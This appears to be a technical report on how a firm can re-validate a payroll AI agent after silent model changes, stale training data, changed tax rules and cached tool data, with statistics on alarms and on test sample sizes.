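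The main advantage is the low price. Chauvin and colleagues calculated what a year of hourly sampling would cost at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and compared how well three methods detect small changes. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them further, adding noise or deleting weights. A method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered model as more different from the original than a fresh sample from the original, so guessing scores 0.5.

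| Method | Cost per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality test on 50-token answers | $146 | 0.670 |

Cost matters most to someone who monitors many endpoints all year. A firm that needs one comparison before a July filing can afford any of these methods and should give more weight to the last column.

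Most services do not return log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23 per cent) did. Providers can also restrict the method, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, so one-token queries no longer worked there.

### Border inputs

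A method that needs only the model's answers can be almost as sensitive if it uses the right prompts. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always pick its most probable token, and for most prompts it does. But for a few prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable, and tiny numerical differences between requests decide which one appears. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one.

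Their program finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each of these 50 times and stores the results as a reference. Later checks send five of these prompts three times each. Several prompts are necessary because a single prompt can easily suggest a change when there was none. If two answers are still equally likely, all three requests will give the same one a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The chance that this happens to all five prompts is about one in a thousand (0.25⁵).

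In tests on altered versions of nine small models, the method scored 0.9 on the scale used above. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival that used only text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The program found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts it tried and whether the researchers paid for reasoning tokens. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the more expensive models a firm would use for tax work. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the user cannot see the first token the model produces.

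Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking, but the period was too short and the two sets of endpoints too different for a firm comparison. One change has a confirmed cause. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. It had announced this in its public changelog, so customers could have learned of the change without testing. An alarm from the test doesn't show whether the provider concealed a change or announced it where the customer didn't look.

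### Comparisons with a trusted copy

These methods can reveal a change since January only if the firm saved some answers in January. If it didn't, but the model's weights are openly available, the firm can compare the service with its own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once and to a local copy 100 times.

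The method scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. For each prompt, it then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly across the range. If the service's model is different, its answers may cluster at one end because they contain tokens that the local model would rarely choose. A standard test then measures how far the 100 positions, one per prompt, are from an even spread.

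The method needs only one paid request per prompt, and its prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model. It usually detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight better than Gao and colleagues' test did, but neither method could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. Zhu and colleagues found that the older test, which compares text character by character in this setting, flagged a Mistral model on one service in every trial. This happened because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21 per cent of trials.

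The payroll firm cannot use this method if its provider keeps the weights private. Even with open weights, the method only shows whether the service differs from the original model. If the service was already running a compressed model when the firm validated it in January, a difference from the original in July does not indicate a change.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, replace the local copy with an official service that the auditor trusts. They prompt the official service and the audited one to make simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour, and compare how often each option comes up, since these frequencies differ between models. An audit takes five prompts and 250 requests, and it cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. They report high detection rates across 16 models, including recent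 proprietary ones. A firm could use the same prompts to compare one service in January and July, though Miao and colleagues did not test comparisons over time.

They also show that such a test can detect a difference when the model is the same but the instructions or settings sent with a request have changed. For some models, a minor edit is enough. The firm should therefore send its test prompts with the same instructions and settings each time, including a fixed date.

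### How much an alarm should change the firm's mind

A daily test that wrongly reports a difference 5 per cent of the time would raise about 18 false alarms a year, while real changes average 0.86 a year. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter criterion, such as the 12 standard deviations used in log-probability tracking or a rule that a change must last several days.

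The same test is more useful if the firm runs it once, on 20 July. At the average rate, there is a 36 per cent chance that the model service has changed since January. Assume the test detects 77.4 per cent of changes and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that there has been a change rises to

(0.36 × 0.774) / (0.36 × 0.774 + 0.64 × 0.05) ≈ 90 per cent.

If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, still slightly above the 10 per cent tolerance. The exact figures are unreliable because the inputs come from different services and different kinds of change, but they show that one test of this strength that finds nothing reduces the chance by about two thirds. More prompts or a more sensitive method would reduce it further.

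None of this shows whether the July model files returns correctly. The tests also send prompts straight to the model, so they cannot detect a change in the ledger or rates tool.

### Alarms on graded work

If an agent is working and somebody grades its results, the firm can monitor the quality of the work directly. A simple failure rate is slow to respond, because months of good results dilute the recent bad ones. The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting industrial output, gives more weight to a recent run of failures. Chauvin and colleagues mention it as a possible alarm rule for log probabilities, but it suits graded filings as well:

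S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is 1 if filing t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and S starts at zero. The allowance k should lie between the failure rate the firm accepts and the rate it wants to catch. With k = 0.05, each failure adds 0.95 to S and each correct filing subtracts 0.05. If h = 2, three failures in a row take S to 0.95, 1.90 and 2.85, and the third raises the alarm. Starting from zero, any three failures within 19 graded filings are also enough to raise it.

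The "max" keeps the sum from going below zero. Without it, 200 correct filings would take the sum to −10, and the agent would have to fail 13 times in a row before triggering an alert.

The average number of graded filings before an alarm follows from the rule, if failures are independent of each other:

| True failure rate | Average wait with h = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2% (as in January) | About 1,060 filings |
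| 5% | 123 filings |
| 10% | 38 filings |
| 20% | 16 filings |

The first row is the average wait for a false alarm, and the others are detection delays. A firm whose accountant grades 20 filings a month would have a false alarm about once every four and a half years, but would need about two months to notice that the failure rate had risen from 2 to 10 per cent. Lowering h to 1 cuts that delay from 38 filings to 22, but brings a false alarm every 214 filings, or about every 11 months. No setting improves both numbers, so the firm has to decide whether an unnecessary investigation is worse than a few extra weeks of wrong returns.

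If the agent breaks a floor, the firm should stop it that day without waiting for the sum. An alarm can also have a cause outside the agent. Three failures in a row may all come from one client with a badly kept ledger, or the firm may have taken on restaurants whose returns are harder than the January cases. The accountant has to read the failed filings before concluding that the agent has become worse.

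### Late, missing and unreliable grades

The rule works only if the grades arrive, and an error in an accepted return may not surface for a year. If the firm's software counts every accepted return as correct, each of these errors subtracts 0.05 from the sum instead of adding 0.95, and the chart shows improvement even when the agent is getting worse. The software should leave a filing out of the sum until someone has checked it. When a late grade arrives, the software should insert it at the filing date and recalculate from there, since the alarm may date from March even if the firm learns of it in June.

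An accountant who grades only odd-looking filings will overestimate the agent's failure rate and miss errors in filings that look normal. A random sample avoids these problems. The firm can still check odd-looking filings separately, without including the results in the sum.

These difficulties are general, according to the NIST report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues, which draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists detecting drift as a challenge in monitoring whether a system still works as intended. Workshop participants also complained that they could not see into the models they depended on, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after an anomaly. How often to monitor is still an open question. The number of human reviewers also does not grow as fast as the number of users, and participants asked how to combine human grading with grading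 by a language model.

Using a model to grade filings would solve the shortage of labels, but the firm would then depend on that model too. If the provider changes the grading model, the recorded failure rate can rise or fall even though the payroll agent has stayed the same. The firm can check for this by having the grader score the same set of old filings, with known errors, each month, since any change in those scores must come from the grader.

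### Monitoring the reasoning instead of the result

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor that works without grades by tracking changes in the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts. Their theory is that a large shift in this text deserves attention even if the outputs look normal. For example, a credit agent might still approve 73 per cent of applications, but for different reasons than before.

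The monitor converts the reasoning from each validation run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages these into a reference vector g. It does the same for the most recent 100 runs in real use, which gives p. The drift is

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖),

which is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If D exceeds a threshold δ, the agent gets a soft flag and a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If D exceeds 1.5δ, or a soft flag lasts too long, the system takes the agent out of service.

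Their most useful finding is that an obvious way to set δ makes the monitor flag unchanged agents far too often. The method is to split the validation runs into two halves, measure the distance between them many times, and choose a threshold that only 5 per cent of the distances exceed. For agents in the top risk tier, this compares two averages of 250 runs each, but in use the monitor compares an average of 500 runs with an average of only 100. Random variation makes an unchanged agent's typical distance proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in calibration and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use, which is 50 per cent larger. Because the vectors have 128 numbers, D stays close to its typical value, so nearly every measurement exceeds the threshold. In simulation, the monitor soft-flagged unchanged top-tier agents about 90 per cent of the time instead of 5.

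The fix is to calibrate the monitor with the same sample sizes as in real use, by repeatedly drawing 500 runs and 100 runs from the validation data. In the simulation, the corrected monitor cleared all 10 unchanged agents and gave hard flags to all 7 agents whose vectors the researchers had shifted.

The calibration error is real and would affect any monitor that makes the same mistake. The perfect detection result is much weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the vectors artificially, without running a language model, and introduced a large shift. Nobody has shown that the monitor would notice a payroll agent that begins to confuse gross and net pay, which might change only a few words of its reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. A new model version puts the agent in the pending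 state and empties the store of recent runs, so the monitor has to start again when it would be most useful to the firm.

### An agent that has been idle

The CUSUM changes only when the agent files a return, so if it is zero in January and the agent files nothing until July, it will still be zero then, whatever the provider has done. At two returns a year, detecting a failure rate of 10 per cent would take 19 years on average, and filling the trajectory monitor's window of 100 runs would take 50 years. For a rarely used domain, only test prompts to the model and its tools, or scheduled tests of the whole agent, can give a warning before the next real filing.

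The firm can prepare for this in January at little expense. On the day of the validation tests, it can save a set of answers for later comparison, using a method that suits what the provider's service returns. It can also save a few queries with known answers for each tool. In July, it repeats both checks before the agent starts. This takes minutes and, for a single filing, provides much of the benefit of continuous monitoring.

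Checking throughout the idle months has two further benefits. If a test in May reveals a new model, the firm has weeks rather than hours to retest the agent before a tax deadline. If the agent has been working in another domain, the date of the alarm also shows which of its recent results should be rechecked. Weekly checks would be enough for both purposes.

A scheduled test of the whole agent also covers faults that appear only when the model and the tools work together. It might consist of ten payroll cases a month in the test copy of the authority's system. If a change made the agent fail one case in ten, one month's cases would expose it about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and two months' cases about 88 per cent. If any of these checks raises an alarm, that is a reason to stop relying on the January result until further tests restore it. A check that finds no change in the model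 does not show that the model's knowledge of the domain is current, because a model that answers exactly as it did in January still has the same knowledge of the withholding table as it did then.

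## Stale training data and a changed domain

Even if the January model had stayed in service and nothing else in the agent's configuration had changed, the agent could file wrong returns in July because the new withholding table took effect on 1 June. An employee on 9,000 a month owed 2,150 in tax in May and owes 2,060 from June.

The old figure may remain in the model's weights, the instructions, a stored note or the rates tool's copy of the table, and these go out of date separately. The firm can edit the instructions and refresh the tool's copy, but only the provider can change the weights.

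Outdated knowledge is hard to spot in a model's answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. Rules from February 2024 set the EU limit at 15 µg/dL. The model, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, based its advice on higher American thresholds that were also out of date, and it expressed no doubt.

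### Stated and effective cutoffs

A provider usually states one knowledge cutoff for every subject. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can mislead. It defines the effective cutoff for each source of text as the date of the version that the model matches best. In its opening example, a person takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff in 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

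"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" measured the perplexity of language models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. Perplexity is lower the better the model predicts the text. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data came from before 2023, because web crawls contain many old copies and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. Training data on tax rates probably has the same problem, since superseded tables stay on accountants' websites for years.

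Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five newer models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, it gave May 2019. Across 13 models, old and new, the perplexity date was on average 2.7 years before the end of the training data. They count this gap as an error because they want to know when the training data ends. The gap matters to the payroll firm because a model can have data up to 2023 and still be most familiar with the world of 2019. However, perplexity measures familiarity with a text and does not show which tax rate the model would give if asked.

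Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score suddenly fell.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured falls | Questions declined after the last fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
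| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events in the next 22 months and 0.05 on later ones, so its knowledge was patchier for almost two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than checking the provider's page. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave a date nearly three years earlier than OpenAI's.

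A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The release date is a firmer limit, because weights the provider fixed in April cannot contain a table the authority published in May.

None of these measurements covers payroll. A firm can make its own by switching off the agent's tools and asking the model for a few dozen figures spread across the past few withholding tables. If the model gets the 2023 and 2024 figures right and half of the 2025 ones wrong, the firm has a rough estimate of its effective cutoff for payroll.

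### Whether a model notices that its knowledge is old

A model with fixed weights has no clock, so it depends on the harness for the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models with and without a date in the input. They asked for the current year, and they also compared the probabilities of "was" and "is" as the next word after openings such as "In 2024 there". The year implied by the model's wording is the first one for which "was" is no longer more likely than "is". Without a date, both tests gave a year within about one year of the end of the training data for models trained to follow instructions.

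Putting a target year in the system prompt corrected the year a model gave much more often than it corrected the model's wording. A small model trained to use such dates gave the right year for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its wording matched the target year for only 1.7 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, the figures were 100 and 53 per cent.

This was a severe test because the targets ran from 1900 to 2250 and only an exact match counted. The small model's implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so for a filing in 2026 it would be wrong by at most seven years. The experiment also covered only dates and verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model can notice that its withholding figures are old, which requires comparing today's date with its cutoff and recalling that withholding tables change.

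The last column of the table above comes closer to testing whether models notice the limits of their knowledge. The models that Pęzik and colleagues tested declined between 13 per cent (Gemma 3 4B) and 99 per cent (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions after the last measured fall. But the prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know, and many questions named a date or a recent event. "How much tax is due on 9,000?" contains no such hint. Pęzik and colleagues warn that even models with access to search may fail to recognise that an answer depends on time when the question does not indicate it.

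The firm should therefore not leave the decision to the model. The harness can supply the date and block any return if the log has no call to the rates tool for the right pay period.

### A list of changes in the domain

The harness can force a lookup, but it cannot check whether the agent handles the new rule correctly. For that, the firm needs a list of changes in its domain, with their dates, and a way to compare them with its evidence of the agent's competence. An accountant can compile the list from the tax authority's bulletins. A clinic would list revised treatment guidelines, and a software company would list new versions of the libraries it uses.

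Two comparisons matter for each change. If the authority published it after the model's effective cutoff, the agent must get the rule from somewhere other than the weights. The second comparison decides whether to retest. Let V be the date of the rules that the last passed tests followed, d the date on which the change takes effect, and p the pay period of the requested return. The firm needs to retest the tasks that depend on the change if

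V < d ≤ p.

V is the date of the rules in the answer key, not the date of the test run. For the January model, with reliable knowledge to March 2025 and tests based on the rules of 1 January 2026, an invented list might look like this:

| Change | Published | In force | In the model's reliable knowledge? | In the January tests? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension ceiling | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes | None while the lookup works |
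| Tax on employer housing | 2 March 2026 | 1 April 2026 | No | No | None; outside the validated scope |
| Withholding table | 4 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | No | No | Retest cases that use the table |
| Form for starters and leavers | 15 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | No | No | Retest before the first return on the new form |

A rule newer than the model's training cutoff does not necessarily invalidate earlier evidence of competence. The model could not have known the 2026 pension ceiling in January, but the agent still passed 23 of 24 pension cases, so the tests already cover its ability to look the ceiling up.

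The withholding table meets the condition for a return covering June. After correcting the expected answers for the 212 cases that use the table, the firm has to choose cases that can reveal the fault. Suppose the new table changes the tax only on monthly wages above 8,000, and only six of the 212 cases include such a wage. An agent still using the old table would pass the other 206, and a random sample of 20 cases would miss all six about 55 per cent of the time. The firm should therefore run all six and write more cases with high wages, including one for an employee whose pay crosses the threshold during the year.

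If a client asks in July for a correction to its March return, the new table does not apply, because it took effect after the period that return covers. The agent needs the old table, and a rates tool that offers only the current one would supply the wrong figures. The firm should therefore include a few requests to correct earlier returns in its tests.

### Slow and fast domains

The facts needed to transcribe nineteenth-century land registers hardly change, so an agent doing this work may have an empty list of changes for years, and an old training cutoff does little harm. Payroll rules change a few times a year, and the authority announces most changes in advance. A person can maintain the payroll list in an hour a month.

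Code that depends on outside libraries changes much faster. A project with 40 libraries, each with two incompatible releases a year, would face 80 changes a year, or more than one a week. Suppose a model learned version 3 of a library but the project uses version 4. If version 4 dropped a function, the program stops with an error when it calls that function, and a coding agent can read the error and look up the replacement. If version 4 kept the function but now rounds to the nearest cent instead of down, the program still runs but produces different totals.

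Whether a call is outdated depends on the installed version, not the latest one. If the project stays on version 3, the older model's knowledge is correct, and a newer model may write calls that version 3 does not support. Re-validation can start automatically here, because software projects usually keep a file of the exact versions they install. A program can compare this file with the one from the last validation, then rerun the tests that use any library whose version has changed. It should compare the results as well as count the errors, or it will miss the change in rounding.

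Everyday web tasks provide a measurement of how quickly answers expire in a fast domain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, gave agents 77 tasks such as choosing a product or planning a trip. A judging program scored the results partly by checking claims against the cited web pages as they stood on the day of judging. Huang and colleagues then had it judge one fixed set of results again later:

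| Time of judging | Mean score |
|---|---|
| At once | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The agents' work was the same each time, so the fall came from changes in the web. The fall is too large to be noise from the judging program, whose scores varied by less than one point when it judged another fixed set five times. Some of the fall may come from unreachable pages, since the program treats claims that rely on them as unverified.

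Huang and colleagues also ran three agents afresh on two dates 30 days apart and had each set of results judged immediately. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents kept the same ranking. The old answers had become less valid, but the agents' ability to produce current ones had not noticeably changed. Similarly, the payroll firm should not reuse a stored calculation from May, but an expired calculation is not evidence that the agent has become worse.

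The fresh runs are weaker evidence about validation in general. They cover three agents over one month, on tasks where finding current information is a large part of the work. The criteria for success also stayed fixed, so the runs don't show how agents handle a change in what counts as correct, such as a new tax form. An agent that is good at finding today's prices may still fill in the new form wrongly.

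### Search as a remedy

An agent may be able to make up for stale training data by looking things up. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed weights make it hard for a model to adapt to new regulations. It presents tools and retrieval (fetching documents and adding them to the model's input) as the remedy, because the agent then relies on a database of statutes instead of its training. The payroll agent's results support this, since it passed 294 cases under rules newer than its reliable knowledge.

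In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without search. Search improved the overall accuracy of every model. GPT-5.4 rose from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent, the best result, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0 to 64.6. Newer models may do better. Some of the questions also came from a set whose writers had refined it until leading models failed, so GPT-5.4's failure rate of about 30 per cent with search does not predict how often a model would fail at payroll questions.

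The cause of the failures matters more than their number. For each wrong answer, a program first checked whether the search had returned the information needed. It then reran the model with only the correct documents and, if the model succeeded, reran it with the other search results added. If the model failed this second rerun, the extra pages had misled it. The two best models failed mainly because of mistakes made after the search, and most of these mistakes came from conflicting pages.

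Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of documents to find out which kinds of page do the damage. Each set contained the correct evidence:

| Other documents in the set | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a similar question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and falsified pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
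| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

For a payroll agent that searches the open web, an outdated page would be last winter's table, and a page on a similar question might be another country's table. If an accounting website reposted the old table in July, that would be an old page with a new date. The models relied heavily on such surface features. Accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points when Hu and colleagues swapped the web domains of correct and misleading documents without changing the text. They created the falsified pages themselves, so the last two rows describe a more hostile web than the firm is likely to encounter.

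Asking a model to judge each document before answering does not reliably help. In the fourth row's setting, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8. The firm knows where the right answer is published, so it would be simpler to give the model a tool that returns the authority's own table for a stated pay period. The model would then have no conflicting pages to choose between.

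A model's memory can also conflict with a page it retrieves. One EverydayBench task was to list the next meetings of eight conferences. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna placed one of them in Nashville, the site of an earlier meeting, but cited a page that gave Seattle. Across four high-scoring agents, 3.9% of deliverable parts lost points because a value differed from the cited page. Across six cheap agents, 5.2% did. Huang and colleagues do not separate remembered values from misread ones, so these percentages are upper limits for errors caused by memory.

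A firm can test for the error by loading a slightly altered table that exists nowhere else into the rates tool in its test environment. If the agent's returns use the altered figures, it used the tool's data. If they contain the real figures from some past year, it relied on its memory or its instructions, even though the log shows a lookup.

### The age of the data behind a lookup

The rates tool may itself read from a cache, a stored copy that saves it from contacting the tax authority for every return. If nobody has refreshed the copy since May, even a correct lookup gives the old table. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this kind of error.

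They simulated a company that manages software licences, with data in two databases, an online service and a set of contracts. Every change, such as a new price or a departing employee, goes into a dated ledger. The correct answer to a question can therefore be computed for any day, without relying on the copies the agent reads. If a is the agent's answer, G(T) the correct answer at the time of the question and G(T_eff) the correct answer when the agent's data was last refreshed, there is a freshness error when

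a ≠ G(T) and a = G(T_eff).

An answer that matches neither the old information nor the current information is a reasoning error. The distinction is useful for re-validation because stale data and reasoning errors need different fixes. If the payroll agent's June return is wrong but would have been right under May's table, the firm should first look for an old copy of the table. If the return is wrong under both tables, updating the copy will not fix it.

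The system under test refreshed licence assignments and staff records every day, prices every seven days and contract terms every 30 days. Singh and colleagues asked 180 questions either 1 or 28 days after building the caches, with these refreshes switched on or off:

| | After 1 day | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 freshness errors | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | 45 |

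The cache's age made little difference as long as refreshes were on, because most of the data was only days old. Without refreshes, the data aged for the whole period and errors increased.

The errors at 28 days also show which data needs refreshing. Without refreshes, 20 of the 45 errors came from prices, 15 from staff records and 10 from assignments. Contract terms caused none because contracts rarely changed, even though the terms were 29 days old with or without refreshes. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk of stale data depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the data's rate of change.

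The payroll firm can calculate this risk by extending the earlier formula for unnoticed changes. If an entry changes at random λ times a year and the tool refreshes it every w years, a request arrives at a random point in the cycle. The average chance that the copy is out of date is

1 − (1 − exp(−λw)) / (λw),

which depends only on the product λw and is about λw/2 when that is small. A client's staff list that changes 50 times a year and refreshes daily has the same product as a tax table that changes twice a year and refreshes every 25 days. Both are out of date for about 7 per cent of requests. If the staff list refreshed only once a week, the figure would be 36 per cent.

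The tax table changes on known dates rather than at random, so the firm can do better by using its list of changes to schedule a refresh for 1 June. A quarterly refresh on 1 April and 1 July would look reasonable on average but would supply the old table for all of June.

ChurnBench is better evidence for the effect of switching refreshes off than for the multiplication rule. Errors rose from 4 to 45 when refreshes were switched off, and nothing else differed between the two runs. Singh and colleagues inferred the rule from where the errors occurred and did not test it by varying the intervals. They used one model and synthetic data. Even with refreshes on, overall accuracy at 28 days was 65.0 per cent, and most of the reasoning errors came from questions about quantities that nobody had registered in the system. Fresh data therefore does not show that an agent is competent, and a low score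 on this benchmark is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason.

### Why a newer model needs its own validation

By July the firm's provider has replaced the model. Suppose it released the new one in April 2026, with reliable knowledge to December 2025. The later cutoff creates a fault that the January suite can't detect. The old model had to look up the withholding table in force in January, but the new one may have learned it in training. It could pass the January cases from memory, without using the rates tool properly, and then file wrong returns for June. Cases based on the June table would expose this, because the authority published that table after the model's release.

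A later stated cutoff doesn't guarantee more recent knowledge either. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b a year after the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff nine months later than GPT-4o's. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, however, its scores began to drop for events one month earlier than GPT-4o's did. On events before the drop, it averaged 0.72 out of 2, against 1.46 for GPT-4o. It also declined only 32 per cent of questions about later events, against 99 per cent for GPT-4o. This is an extreme comparison, because gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model and not GPT-4o's direct successor. It still shows that a customer who switched because of the later release and cutoff dates could get a model that has less knowledge and guesses more often.

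A model that knows the current rules can also recall older ones poorly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions about current clinical guidelines and the same questions about earlier versions. Their accuracy on the earlier versions was 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on the current ones. If the same is true of tax rules, a model that has learned the latest table may be unreliable when correcting last year's return unless the rates tool supplies the old table.

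## How much evidence restores a validation

By 20 July, the payroll agent has a new model, a ledger tool with a new format and a new withholding table to apply. The firm has to decide how many new test cases, and which ones, would justify relying on it again. The number depends on what the firm wants to claim. A few dozen passes can rule out a badly broken agent, but to claim that the agent fails fewer than one case in 100, the firm needs about 300 passes without a failure.

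### Passes without a failure

Suppose the agent fails a share p of all cases, and the results are independent of each other. The chance that it passes n cases in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, chance of passing 59 cases in a row, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. If the payroll agent passes all 59, the firm can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 5 per cent. Claiming a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence requires 299 straight passes. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean cases, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

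*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on the recurring decisions of LLM agents, uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting data. After 150 consecutive conversations without a new kind of decision, fewer than 2 per cent of future conversations should contain one. The paper adds two conditions that also apply to payroll. The tester must fix the number of cases in advance, and the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. The firm took on restaurants as clients in spring, so passes on its earlier mix of clients provide little evidence about the new one.

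If the agent fails some cases, the firm needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | Cases needed for "below 5%" | Cases needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The firm has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it runs 59 cases, sees one failure and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it gives a bad agent a second chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would pass this two-stage test 7.5 per cent of the time.

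Requiring a test with no failures also rejects good agents. An agent that fails 2 per cent of cases, as the payroll agent did in January, has only a 30 per cent chance of passing 59 in a row. A longer test can allow some failures. The exact upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more failures than the test found. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this limit for the errors of models that grade answers. For January's 6 failures in 300 cases, the limit is 3.9 per cent. It stays below 5 per cent with up to 8 failures in 300, and an agent with a true failure rate of 2 per cent has 8 or fewer about 85 per cent of the time.

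### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

If an accountant has to grade every case by hand, the firm may want to stop early. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a sequential test for agents, which checks the evidence after each case. The tester names two pass rates, such as 95 per cent (good enough) and 85 per cent (too low). Each result then adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is at the first rate than at the second:

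- a pass adds ln(0.95 / 0.85) = 0.111
- a failure adds ln(0.05 / 0.15) = −1.099

With a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, the agent passes the test when the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944 and fails when it reaches −2.944. Twenty-seven straight passes are enough, bringing the total to 3.003. Each failure adds about ten to the number of passes the agent needs. Three failures among the first six cases fail the agent and end the test.

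An agent with a true pass rate of 98 per cent needs about 35 cases on average, and one with a rate of 95 per cent needs a little over 50. A test with a fixed number of cases and the same error limits needs roughly 90. *AgentAssay* gives a similar figure, about 109 trials, for a fixed-size test that distinguishes a 90 per cent pass rate from 80 per cent with slightly looser error limits.

Twenty-seven straight passes favour a pass rate of 95 per cent over 85, but on their own they only limit the failure rate to about 10 per cent. An agent with a true pass rate of 90 per cent would still be revalidated about 40 per cent of the time. Choosing stricter rates closes this gap but requires more testing. To tell 99 per cent from 97, the firm would need 145 straight passes, plus about 54 more for each failure.

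The firm should also shuffle its 300 cases. In January, the agent passed all 140 that involve only salaried staff. If these came first, the test could end after 27 of the easiest cases.

### Repeated runs of one case

All these calculations assume independent results. Suppose the agent passes six cases ten times each. If the 60 passes were independent, they would put an upper limit of 5 per cent on the failure rate. But if each case gives the same result every time, the firm has learned about only six cases, and the limit is 39 per cent.

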